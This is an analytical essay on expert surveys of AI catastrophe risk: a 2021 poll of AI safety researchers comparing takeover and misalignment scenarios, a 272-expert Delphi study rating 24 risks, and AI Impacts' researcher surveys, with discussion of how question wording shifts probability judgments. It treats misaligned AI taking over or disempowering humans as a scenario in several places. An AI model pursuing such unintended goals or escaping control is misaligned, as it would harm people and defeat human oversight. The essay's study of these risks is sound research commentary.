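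Most respondents also thought at least one scenario was unlikely, with 77% giving 5% or less to at least one and 51% to at least two. They must have differed on which scenarios were unlikely, because every named scenario had a median of at least 10%.

The 75 respondents had little confidence in their own numbers. On a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as sure as they would be about the odds of a fair die), the median was 2. Some of the spread may therefore reflect guesswork rather than firm disagreement.

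Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate of the likelihood of the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. According to the paper, this need not mean they had come to doubt the scenario itself, as they may have decided that another catastrophe would probably happen first.

Astral Codex Ten expected higher numbers for war and misuse by the same reasoning, since people could destroy themselves with AI's help before anyone builds a superintelligence. One possible reply is that even a full nuclear war might not be an existential catastrophe, as the RAND team's findings on extinction suggest, while a permanent AI takeover would always count as one.

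### Three scenarios with one cause

Most readers would understand three of the five scenarios as involving AI systems that pursue goals people did not intend: "Superintelligence" and both parts of "What failure looks like". When Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for these three, the median total was 50%.

That can be consistent with three medians of about 10% each, because medians do not add up the way individual answers do. The invented respondents below illustrate this.

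| Respondent | "Superintelligence" | Part 2 | Part 1 | Total for the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 10% | 30% | 10% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** | **50%** |

The first three columns show that these three people disagree about which scenario is most likely, and no scenario has a median above 10%. But the last column shows that all three think there is an even chance that the catastrophe came from misaligned AI.

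The respondents did not all agree. The published results give the median of the totals but not their spread, so half of the group might have been near 80% and the other half near 20%. When a reader asked whether people who favoured one scenario also tended to favour another, Clarke found only weak correlations. These are hard to interpret because a person who is very worried about misalignment might raise all three numbers, but when people are dividing up 100%, raising one number leaves less for the others.

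A breakdown of the means gives much the same picture, with 49% for the three misaligned-AI scenarios, 26% for war and misuse together, and 25% for "other". (The 26% is lower than the separate means for war and misuse would suggest. Some people may have left one of them blank, in which case the separate means come from different groups.)

Not all of the 25% for "other" is evidence for different causes. Some respondents described what they had in mind, and Clarke and a co-author later noted that at least a few of these descriptions were explicitly variations on the three misaligned-AI scenarios. Counting a fifth of the "other" share as misaligned AI would raise the mean for misaligned AI to 54%. Counting all of it would give an upper limit of 74%, but Clarke and his co-author thought the true figure was probably closer to 50%.

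No scenario stands out when the scenarios are listed separately, but when they are grouped by cause, misalignment accounts for about half of the probability, roughly twice as much as war and misuse combined. Grouping by cause is more useful to somebody deciding whether to fund alignment research, since that person cares less about whether one misaligned system takes over or several do. The separate list is more useful for predicting what a catastrophe would look like. Clarke himself later grouped misaligned systems together in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*.

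However, the 50% may partly reflect the list of options. Three of the six involved misaligned AI, so a respondent who knew nothing and spread the probability evenly would have given them half. The 50% may also include some misuse, because the description of "Superintelligence" doesn't specify where the system's hostile goals came from. If a terrorist built them in on purpose, the catastrophe would be misuse, but it would still be counted as misalignment in the regrouped figure.

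The figure also doesn't mean that solving alignment would halve the risk. Suppose misaligned AI causes 50 out of 100 catastrophes, but in 10 of those 50 cases a war would have ended civilisation a few years later anyway. Perfect alignment would then prevent only 40 catastrophes, or fewer if the aligned systems made misuse easier.

One reader, Maxime Riche, tried to turn the survey into research priorities. He matched each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely, and calculated that improving cooperation would be about half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. Clarke doubted that the results could support this, because the respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and one kind of work could affect several of them. For example, he strongly expected some forms of cooperation to make both catastrophic misalignment and war less likely. If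 he is right, a lack of cooperation could also be a common cause, but the survey would not have revealed this because it was not one of the options.

Riche replied that the three misaligned-AI scenarios did not seem to overlap very much with the other two. That is plausible for the events as the survey describes them, but scenarios that do not overlap can still share a cause.

The median estimate of about 10% covered every kind of existential catastrophe due to AI, including wars, misuse and futures in which people survive. Astral Codex Ten was therefore wrong to conclude that people working on alignment mostly see about a 10% chance of unaligned AI causing human extinction. If misaligned AI accounts for half of the total risk, as in the regrouping, the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is nearer 5%, and the chance of it causing extinction is lower still. This calculation is rough,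 since multiplying two medians does not give the median of respondents' own estimates.

### How far to trust the numbers

The survey's scenarios were hard to keep separate from the start. About ten people tested the survey before its launch, and their requests went back and forth on whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Several respondents later pointed out that the final versions were not. When scenarios overlap, two people who expect the same future can choose different ones, and the results will then show a disagreement that does not exist. This weakens the claim of disagreement among respondents more than it weakens the 50% total, because confusion among the three misaligned-AI scenarios does not affect their combined total.

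Two readers questioned the survey's broad definition of a catastrophe. One noted that it seemed to include a nuclear war in 2050 in a world that had never built advanced AI, if a well-aligned system would have prevented the war. The authors had meant to include such cases but admitted that they should have made this clear, and at least one respondent remembered being unsure. The other reader objected that the question grouped catastrophes from too much AI with those from too little, which call for opposite remedies. The authors answered that humanity could avoid both by making different decisions about AI, and that they were asking what respondents thought would go wrong, not what to do about it.

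None of the five named scenarios describes a failure to make good use of AI, so respondents who counted such futures probably put them under "other". That could be one reason "other" came out highest. The authors guessed that most people had not thought about these cases and that the effect was small.

The choice of respondents matters more, because they were prominent researchers at organisations concerned with AI risk, and people who think the subject is misguided rarely take such jobs. The survey therefore shows how people who already worry about AI catastrophe divide their concern among the scenarios. Their own work may also have influenced their answers. Astral Codex Ten reports, from the graphs in the full paper, that policy researchers were slightly more concerned about war and misuse, and technical researchers about badly chosen objectives, with differences of roughly 10% versus 15%.

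Outsiders can also do little to check the analysis. The researchers published a summary and offered the full results on request, but they had promised respondents that nobody else would see the raw answers. They did not commit to a method of analysis in advance, which makes it easier to find patterns that are due to chance. They recommend treating the survey as one piece of evidence among many.

The survey is also old. Respondents answered more than two years before ChatGPT was released, and long before anyone could study events like the attack on Hugging Face. Apart from "Superintelligence", almost all of the scenarios had become prominent only in the four years before the survey.

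### Has anyone asked again?

No published survey appears to have repeated the question. In 2023 AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* listed only two surveys of AI safety and governance experts, and only this one asked them to compare scenarios. The other went to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, of whom 44 replied. It asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, a direct estimate of the risk from misalignment that is about six times the 5% calculated above. The respondents and the wording were different, but a gap that large shows that the absolute numbers are unreliable.

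Surveys of AI researchers in general have mostly collected estimates of the total risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI (2024)* comes closest to dividing that risk by cause. Some participants estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and a third group considered only the next 100 years. The medians were all 5% or 10%. Because each participant answered only one version of the question, the results cannot show what share of the total risk anyone attributed to loss of control.

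*Big Picture AI Safety (2024)* interviewed AI safety researchers, asking them to imagine that their community had prevented an existential catastrophe and to explain what it had done. Such answers can reveal a shared cause that a list of scenarios would not show, but they do not give probabilities. The 2026 survey of 272 experts gives probabilities for 24 risks, but its respondents judged each risk separately and never had to divide a single catastrophe among them.

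## What did 272 experts say when 24 risks were rated separately?

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The answers estimate the size of each risk and did not have to add up to 100%, unlike those in the 2021 survey, which were shares of a single catastrophe.

### How the study worked

The researchers ran a *Delphi study*, an anonymous survey with several rounds in which experts see one another's answers and reasons and can revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. In the second and third, participants saw charts of the group's ratings and the comments explaining them. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a well-known colleague, and repeating the survey lets people who misread a definition correct their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

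Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Each person rated only the risks they said they knew about, on average about eight of the 24. As a result, 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 rated environmental harm.

For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm. The points represented how likely each level was "to occur from" the risk over the next five years, according to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, an online chart of the average answers. An expert who put 20 points on "catastrophic" was giving that level a 20% chance. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

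| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

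Experts gave their ratings twice, under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The researchers deliberately kept the second description short because a specific set of policies might have anchored the answers. As a result, two experts may have imagined quite different policies.

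### The ratings

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average probability of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or comparable intangible harm. The table gives the figures for six of these risks.

| Risk | Kind of thing | Raters | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
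|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Precondition | 120 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Deliberate act | 84 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | Outcome | 80 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Misalignment | Cause within the AI system | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | Background condition | 68 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | Malfunction | 71 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

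(Saeri and colleagues put the fall in misalignment at 8 percentage points, to 9%, which implies the starting figure of about 17%. The labels in the second column are judgments, not theirs.)

The intervals show roughly how much an average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts. They don't measure how close the experts are to the truth. The intervals for the first three rows overlap so much that the order of those rows means little.

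The study's headline list of the five most severe risks ranks them by average severity, counting "negligible" as 1 and "catastrophic" as 5, instead of by their chance of catastrophe. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* repeats this list. It includes false information but not misalignment, even though misalignment has the higher chance of catastrophe, because very different answers can produce the same average. An expert who splits the points equally between "substantial" and "severe" gives a risk an average severity of 3.5 and no chance of catastrophe. Another who puts 75 points on "substantial" and 25 on "catastrophic" gives it the same average but a 25% chance of catastrophe. For readers mainly worried about the worst outcomes, the probabilities are more useful than the headline list.

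Five risks stayed above 10% even with mitigation: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the risks with the biggest percentage-point falls started high and so had more room to fall. Comparing proportional falls partly corrects for this. Competitive dynamics fell by nearly 60% of its original figure and power centralisation by a little under 40%, so the experts who rated competition apparently thought that affordable measures could reduce it a lot. But the mitigation scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, and competition is one of the main reasons they might not, so the scenario may treat part of the problem as already solved.

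The experts also disagreed more than the averages show, especially over how many points to put on catastrophe. Some thought misalignment was implausible with current AI, while others thought it was unlikely but would be rapidly catastrophic if it happened. One participant wrote that AI tools were not yet advanced enough to create their own goals. The Delphi method did not settle this disagreement, and the researchers set a formal standard for consensus on other questions but not on severity.

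The experts also answered before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the findings a week after news of the attack and said the attack added to the debate, but the final round had taken place eight months earlier. Whether the attack would have changed the ratings for misalignment is unknown.

### One disaster, four rows

Even if the experts had agreed perfectly, some of the ratings would be hard to interpret. It is fairly clear what a chance of catastrophe "from" weapons means, but less clear for competition, because a race between developers harms people through something else, such as an unsafe system or a war. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calling competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

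In the earlier case, a terrorist makes a virus with a model stolen from a company racing its competitors. If two million people died, their deaths would result from a weapon, a dangerous capability and competitive dynamics. They would also result from governance failure, another of the 24 risks, if a regulator should have demanded better security. Four experts, each rating one of these risks, could all be thinking of the same scenario when they put points on "catastrophic".

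Saeri and colleagues place harm under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, but they acknowledge in a footnote the overlap with dangerous capabilities described earlier. That overlap contradicts the study's supplement, where they justify their choice of categories partly by saying that they designed them to be mutually exclusive, because experts "needed to rate risks that were clearly distinct from one another".

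The ratings suggest that experts did not apply the definitions literally. The definition of dangerous capabilities covers both misuse and misalignment, so read broadly, it includes most of the catastrophes under weapons and most of those under misalignment. If it included all of them, the chance of a catastrophe from either source could be no higher than the 21.5% rating for dangerous capabilities. But weapons were rated at 21% and misalignment at about 17%, which add up to 38%, so the chance of both happening would have to be at least 16.5%. Almost every future with a misalignment catastrophe would then also have one in which people used AI as a weapon, and few experts are likely to believe that. More likely, many raters used a narrower idea of dangerous capabilities, or the three groups of raters held different views.

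The experts' written comments show that they drew the borders between categories in different places. The false information category covers errors that AI systems spread inadvertently, but one expert justified a high rating by citing scams, which are deliberate and have their own category. Another expert cited the war in Ukraine, trade wars and deaths during the COVID pandemic when rating the loss of a shared sense of reality. One reason given for worrying about misalignment was that by 2030 AI systems might do 40 to 80 hours of engineering work on their own, enough for sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Those attacks would belong under weapons and cyberattacks if a person had ordered them.

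The list's mixture of causes and harms also affects a simpler question, which asked all the experts to choose up to three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5%. Misalignment and competitive dynamics were not in the top five. But one participant chose privacy and security, a cause, because failures there let attackers spread misinformation, commit fraud and manipulate elections. Another expert with the same fear about elections might have chosen disinformation.

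### Can the figures be added?

The six probabilities in the table already add up to about 107%, so the sum cannot be the chance that at least one of the catastrophes happens. Probability theory does give limits for that chance. If the risks have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The probability of at least one catastrophe is no lower than the probability of the likeliest one. It is no higher than the sum of the separate probabilities, which it would equal if no two catastrophes could happen together, and it cannot exceed 100%. For the 24 risks, the limits are 21.5% and 100%.

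Where the answer falls between them depends on how the risks are related, and the ratings contain no information about that. Suppose that 18 risks each had exactly a 10% chance and were independent, so that learning that one had happened would not change the odds of the others. The chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 18 times, or about 15%. The chance of at least one would be

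1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

With the six figures from the table and 10% for the other twelve, it would be about 91%.

Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 215 would contain a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. If the risks overlapped completely, those 215 would include all 210 futures with a catastrophe from weapons, all 180 with one from power centralisation, and every future with a catastrophe from any of the other risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 21.5%. The same ratings are therefore compatible with both a danger of about one in five and near certainty.

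Independence is a poor assumption for these risks. Their definitions overlap, so one event can count under several risks, which lowers the total from 91%. A shared cause also lowers it, by an amount that depends on how much of each risk the cause explains. Other effects could raise the total, for instance if one catastrophe made people so cautious that the others became less likely, but they would have to outweigh both of these to bring it above 91%.

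Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of addition. They write that they did not ask for the joint probability and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. In their press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), they also say the figures should not be combined into a single number, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT group behind the study, nevertheless called it "incredibly worrisome" that experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophe in so many areas.

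His concern about breadth has the same problem as the sum. If four of the 18 risks describe one disaster, they are one reason for worry, and "18 of 24" makes the danger look broader than it is. His argument doesn't really need the count, though. He says a 10% chance of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation, so a single AI risk at 21.5% is enough to make his point, provided the figure is about right.

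### Different people rated different risks

Even 21.5% is not a firm lower limit for the group. The limits apply to one person's probabilities, as long as those are consistent. They would also apply to the averages if all 272 experts had rated all 24 risks, because limits of this kind that hold for every individual also hold for the average. But only 120 people rated dangerous capabilities, and a partly overlapping group of 84 rated weapons.

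Suppose that the other 152 experts would have put dangerous capabilities at 10%. The average for the whole panel would then be

(120 × 21.5% + 152 × 10%) ÷ 272 ≈ 15%.

If the missing experts were less worried than the 120, the panel's average estimate of the chance of at least one catastrophe could be below 21.5%. The lower limit would instead rise if they were more worried. The first case seems more likely, since Saeri and colleagues suspect that people are especially concerned about the risks they specialise in. Missing answers can't raise the upper limit, which is already 100%.

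The study's data are public, so somebody could calculate the limits separately for each expert, using only the risks that person rated. That would avoid combining ratings from different groups of experts, but the range would still be wide for anyone who gave several risks a substantial probability. It would be better for a future survey to also ask for the chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens. Comparing that answer with the separate ratings would show how much experts think the risks overlap.

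### Who could reduce many risks at once?

The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how responsible different groups should be for dealing with each risk. Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues explain the developers' rating by noting that one model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Protecting that model, for example with better alignment, filters and security for its weights, could therefore reduce several risks at once.

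This argument concerns a shared precondition rather than a common cause. The responsibility scores aren't evidence of a common cause either, because the researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of the duty to act, the ability to act and the causal contribution to the harm. An actor could therefore score highly on the first two without having caused the harm.

Competition is a more plausible common cause in the researchers' account. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the burden itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. The same pressure gives developers a reason to lobby for weaker regulation, so the two groups with the most responsibility could become less effective at the same time. Experts also mentioned race pressures when explaining the most severe risks. But the researchers never asked them how far a given risk would fall if the race ended,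 so the results don't show how much of the 21% for weapons, for example, is due to competition.

Other risks seem to have causes that work on a single model would not address. For example, a perfectly aligned model could still make its owner too powerful. Experts said power centralisation persists because the companies that develop AI are best placed to profit from it, which helps them develop more. The MIT AI Risk Repository suggests competition policy and labour protections for such problems.

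### Are the probabilities too high?

A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from each of 18 risks is startling, and there are several reasons to suspect the estimate is too high.

People who worry about AI are more likely to answer a survey about its dangers. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually concerned, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than good general forecasters do. They chose specialists anyway because comparing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that generalists lack. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons between risks, although different groups made them, but a weaker defence of the percentages, which depend on skill at estimating probabilities.

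The financial threshold is also low for something called a catastrophe. The researchers first set it at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after testers pointed out that some existing harms, such as cybercrime, already exceed $10 billion a year. That left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. It is also unclear whether the $100 billion had to come from one disaster. The expert who wrote about scams seems to have spread the sum over the five years, because they treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic and thought scams were already far above that. On that reading, millions of small frauds could together count as a catastrophe.

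A loss of $100 billion, a million deaths and the worldwide end of democracy all count as the same level of harm. Saeri and colleagues concede that these may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. Each expert gave one set of points for all ten kinds of harm combined, so the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities can't be divided into separate chances of mass death and large financial losses, and it doesn't measure the chance of extinction.

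Forecasting tournaments, in which participants compete to make accurate predictions, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues cite figures of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, and even the highest is about one-sixtieth of 21.5%. They reply that the tournaments used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The stricter definition must explain some of the gap, since far fewer events could kill 800 million people in five years, but we can't tell how much without asking both groups the same question.

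They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, citing a Metaculus question about AI causing 1,000 deaths or 200 billion dollars in losses. This is weak support, because agreement within an order of magnitude allows a true figure of 1% where the experts said 10%. The thresholds also differ again, since the Metaculus question sets a far lower number of deaths but a larger financial loss.

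Finally, it is unclear what the experts were comparing AI with. In a comment on Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk and not just AI. If they would change little, AI may have added little danger and simply become associated with existing risks. For example, an expert might think disinformation has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophic war without AI and a 10% chance with it. She could answer 10% if she counts every such war in which AI plays a part, or 2% if she counts only the difference AI makes.

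One participant raised the same problem while rating the risk of AI systems working less well for some groups than others. The expert's example was a formula for estimating kidney function that makes some patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. The obvious alternative is an expensive blood test, which those patients' insurance might not cover. Whether the formula has killed people therefore depends on what would have happened without it, and the survey's instructions did not specify which comparison to make.

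## Does the way a risk is divided change the probability experts give it?

Probability judgments, including those of experts, tend to shift with the number and choice of categories offered, an effect called *partition dependence*. The experiments that established this and related effects were not about AI. One of the best known was about a car that would not start.

### Missing branches

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed experienced mechanics a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. It had seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. A second group of mechanics saw the diagram with three branches missing. Cars with those faults now belonged under "all other problems", but the estimate for that category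 rose by only about half as much as it should have. The shortfall was much larger among people who were not mechanics.

As an invented example, suppose the first group put 40 cars in the three branches that the second group never saw, and 8 in "all other problems". The second group should then put 48 in "all other problems". If it included only half of the 40 there, its total would be 28, and the other 20 cars would go into the remaining branches, making those problems look more common than they are.

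*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* tested three possible reasons for the shortfall. People may not think of causes that aren't on the list, they may be unsure which category a cause belongs to, or they may trust that whoever wrote the list included everything important. The paper found that the first reason was a broad problem and that the second made it worse where categories were unclear. The third explained none of the shortfall.

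This suggests that experts will give too little probability to a catch-all category on a list of AI catastrophes. AI researchers may be worse than the mechanics at thinking of what belongs in that category, because nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, whereas mechanics have seen many cars that would not start. In the 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, "other scenarios" nevertheless had the highest average probability, 25%. But some respondents used "other" for variations on scenarios already listed, which inflated the figure, so they may still have given too little probability to scenarios that nobody thought of.

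### Describing the parts

People also tend to judge an event likelier when they read a description of its parts. Tversky and Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that each description has a certain amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If s stands for support, the judged probability of A as opposed to B is

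s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Spelling out what A includes can raise its support, s(A), because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose "an AI catastrophe" has a support of 2 and "no AI catastrophe" has 18, so the judged probability of catastrophe is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%. If describing the catastrophe as "a takeover, a war or a terrorist attack caused by AI" raises its support to 3, the judged probability rises to 3 ÷ 21, or about 14%, although the event may be the same.

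Spelling out why there might be no catastrophe has the opposite effect. If the question mentions that AI progress could stall, safeguards could work or governments could step in, and this raises the support for "no catastrophe" to 27, the answer falls to 2 ÷ 29, or about 7%. Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported both predictions. They also found that when people judge several parts of an event separately, the total tends to exceed their estimate for the whole.

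The pattern has exceptions. Under the original theory, the probabilities people give to an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below what the probability rules require. The error in any particular survey could therefore go in either direction, so we can't correct the probabilities in a long list of AI risks by simply scaling them down.

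### Equal shares

People who know little about a set of options often start by treating them as equally likely. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* gives an example of how two questions about the same event may then lead to different starting points. If you ask how likely Sunday is to be hotter than every other day next week, people may think of two possibilities, hotter and not hotter, and start from one half. If you ask how likely it is that the week's hottest day will be Sunday, they may think of seven days and start from one seventh.

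Researchers call the equal split an *ignorance prior*. According to *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich in 2003 showed that judgments typically lean towards it. One simple model treats an answer as a mixture of what the person believes and an equal share:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1 ÷ K).

Here K is the number of options, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (none) to 1 (the person splits the total evenly). If a person believes an option has a 4% chance and w is 0.25, they will answer 15.5% with two options and 8% with five.

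### One question in several wordings

The clearest evidence that wording affects AI risk estimates comes from AI Impacts' surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023 it randomly assigned the three questions about extinction and severe disempowerment described earlier, one to each participant. All participants also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results:

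| Wording | Respondents | Mean | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effect, one of five options | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |

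The probabilities in the first two rows are in the wrong order. If humans can't control advanced AI and this causes extinction, then AI advances have contributed to extinction, so the second event seems to be part of the first. A part can't be more probable than the whole. AI advances could also cause extinction in other ways, for instance if a terrorist used a perfectly obedient system, so the first figure should, if anything, be higher.

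Each person saw only one of these questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so their average beliefs should have been about the same. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between groups like these). Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 surveys. AI Impacts also randomised the questions in the 2022 survey and found a similar gap, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

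The most likely explanation is that "inability to control" describes how a disaster could happen, which makes it easier to imagine. People often make this kind of mistake even when they see the whole question. In *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, Fischhoff (1985) asked people for the probability that three independent events would all happen. Fewer than half consistently gave a probability no higher than that of the least likely event. A more charitable explanation for the AI results is that some respondents took "AI advances" to mean the technology alone and "inability to control" to include failures by governments and companies, in which case the second event would not be part of the first.

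The medians exaggerate the effect of mentioning control. The median was 5% in the group whose question didn't mention it and 10% in the group whose question did, but the share who answered 10% or more was similar, at 47% and 51%. Because many people choose round numbers, moving that share past one half was enough to raise the median from 5% to 10%.

The mean in the last row, 9%, is also surprisingly low. It should have been higher than the mean in the first row, because "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction and severe disempowerment, and because the question told people to assume that very powerful AI would exist. A tendency to give each option an equal share could explain this. It would pull answers towards 50% when people consider two options, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and towards 20% when they consider five. If that were the only difference between the questions, the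 model above would give a w of about a quarter and an average belief of between 5% and 6%.

That calculation is too simple to rely on. A pull that affected everyone equally would have raised the median of the first question too, but both medians were 5%. The pull may have mainly affected people who were unsure and gave a high number such as 50%. Listing the good outcomes may also have reminded people of reasons for optimism, as support theory predicts.

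Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thought the questions encouraged fear and declined to take part because many of them were written "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Answers to the five-option question partly support him, because people gave lower numbers when the options included good outcomes. But 38% of them still put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome, so alarming questions can't explain all of the concern.

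Other changes of wording had much bigger effects. In a study related to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI in different formats, and their answers differed by a factor of almost a million. People who first saw examples of the odds of rare events gave far lower numbers. AI researchers may be somewhat less affected by the format, because they are used to small probabilities. Those who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher estimates, so a few examples might not change their minds much.

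### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The analysis covers 1,580 researchers, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. When the question asked generally about future AI advances, the mean probability was 18.3% and the median was 10%, twice the 2023 median.

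This doubling is again mostly an effect of round numbers. Across all three extinction wordings, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance in 2024, compared with about 47% in 2023. The combined mean rose from about 16.6% to 18.2%. Researchers had therefore become somewhat more worried, but not twice as worried. Of these researchers, 26% gave at least a 25% chance.

A large wording effect also persisted in the survey's questions about timing. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they didn't give the same chance for every *occupation* until 2098. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close. AI Impacts doesn't know why they are 56 years apart, but the occupation question may make people think of particular obstacles. In the 2023 version, people first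 considered four specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated.

About 10% of the people invited in 2024 replied. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its invitees from.

### Ranking scenarios by concern

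AI Impacts also asked 1,345 of the 2023 participants how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the top five:

1. AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 86%.
2. AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale: 79%.
3. AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses: 73%.
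4. Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations: 73%.
5. AI worsens economic inequality: 71%.

Misalignment scenarios ranked lower by the share of respondents who chose "extreme concern". A powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh, and AI systems with the wrong goals becoming very powerful and reducing the role of humans in decisions came tenth. These rankings need not conflict with the extinction questions, where losing control of AI got the highest mean, because people can reasonably be more concerned about a likely, moderately harmful outcome than about an unlikely but far worse one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that the ratings can't separate how likely people thought a scenario was from how bad they thought it would be.

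Any tendency to divide probability equally among categories doesn't affect this ranking directly, because people rated each scenario separately and the ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total. The choice of scenarios still matters, because misalignment and false or manipulative information each appear twice in the list. If AI Impacts had merged or split these entries, a count of the entries near the top would be different. Only 115 people, about 9% of those asked, added a scenario of their own, and three-quarters of them rated it as a substantial or extreme concern. The other 91% may have thought the list was complete, or may not have thought of anything else.

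### Did the 2021 respondents split the total evenly?

The 2021 survey had six options, so an equal split would have given each one 16.7%. The averages for the five named scenarios ranged from 15% to 18%, which looks like what respondents would say if they had no idea and divided the total evenly.

Strong but opposing views, such as those of the six equal camps imagined earlier, would produce the same averages, so we need to look at the spread of individual answers to distinguish these explanations.

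| | Mean for each option | Average distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone splits evenly | 16.7% | 0 points |
| Six camps, each certain | 16.7% | About 28 points |
| Actual answers | 15–18% for named scenarios, 25% for "other" | 9–18 points |

The spread is far from zero, so most respondents did not simply split the total evenly. The model of equal shares also gives a rough limit on w, the strength the pull toward an even split could have had. With six options, the model predicts that even someone who thinks a scenario is impossible will give it w ÷ 6. An answer of 5% or less therefore means w is at most 0.3, and 77% of respondents gave at least one such answer.

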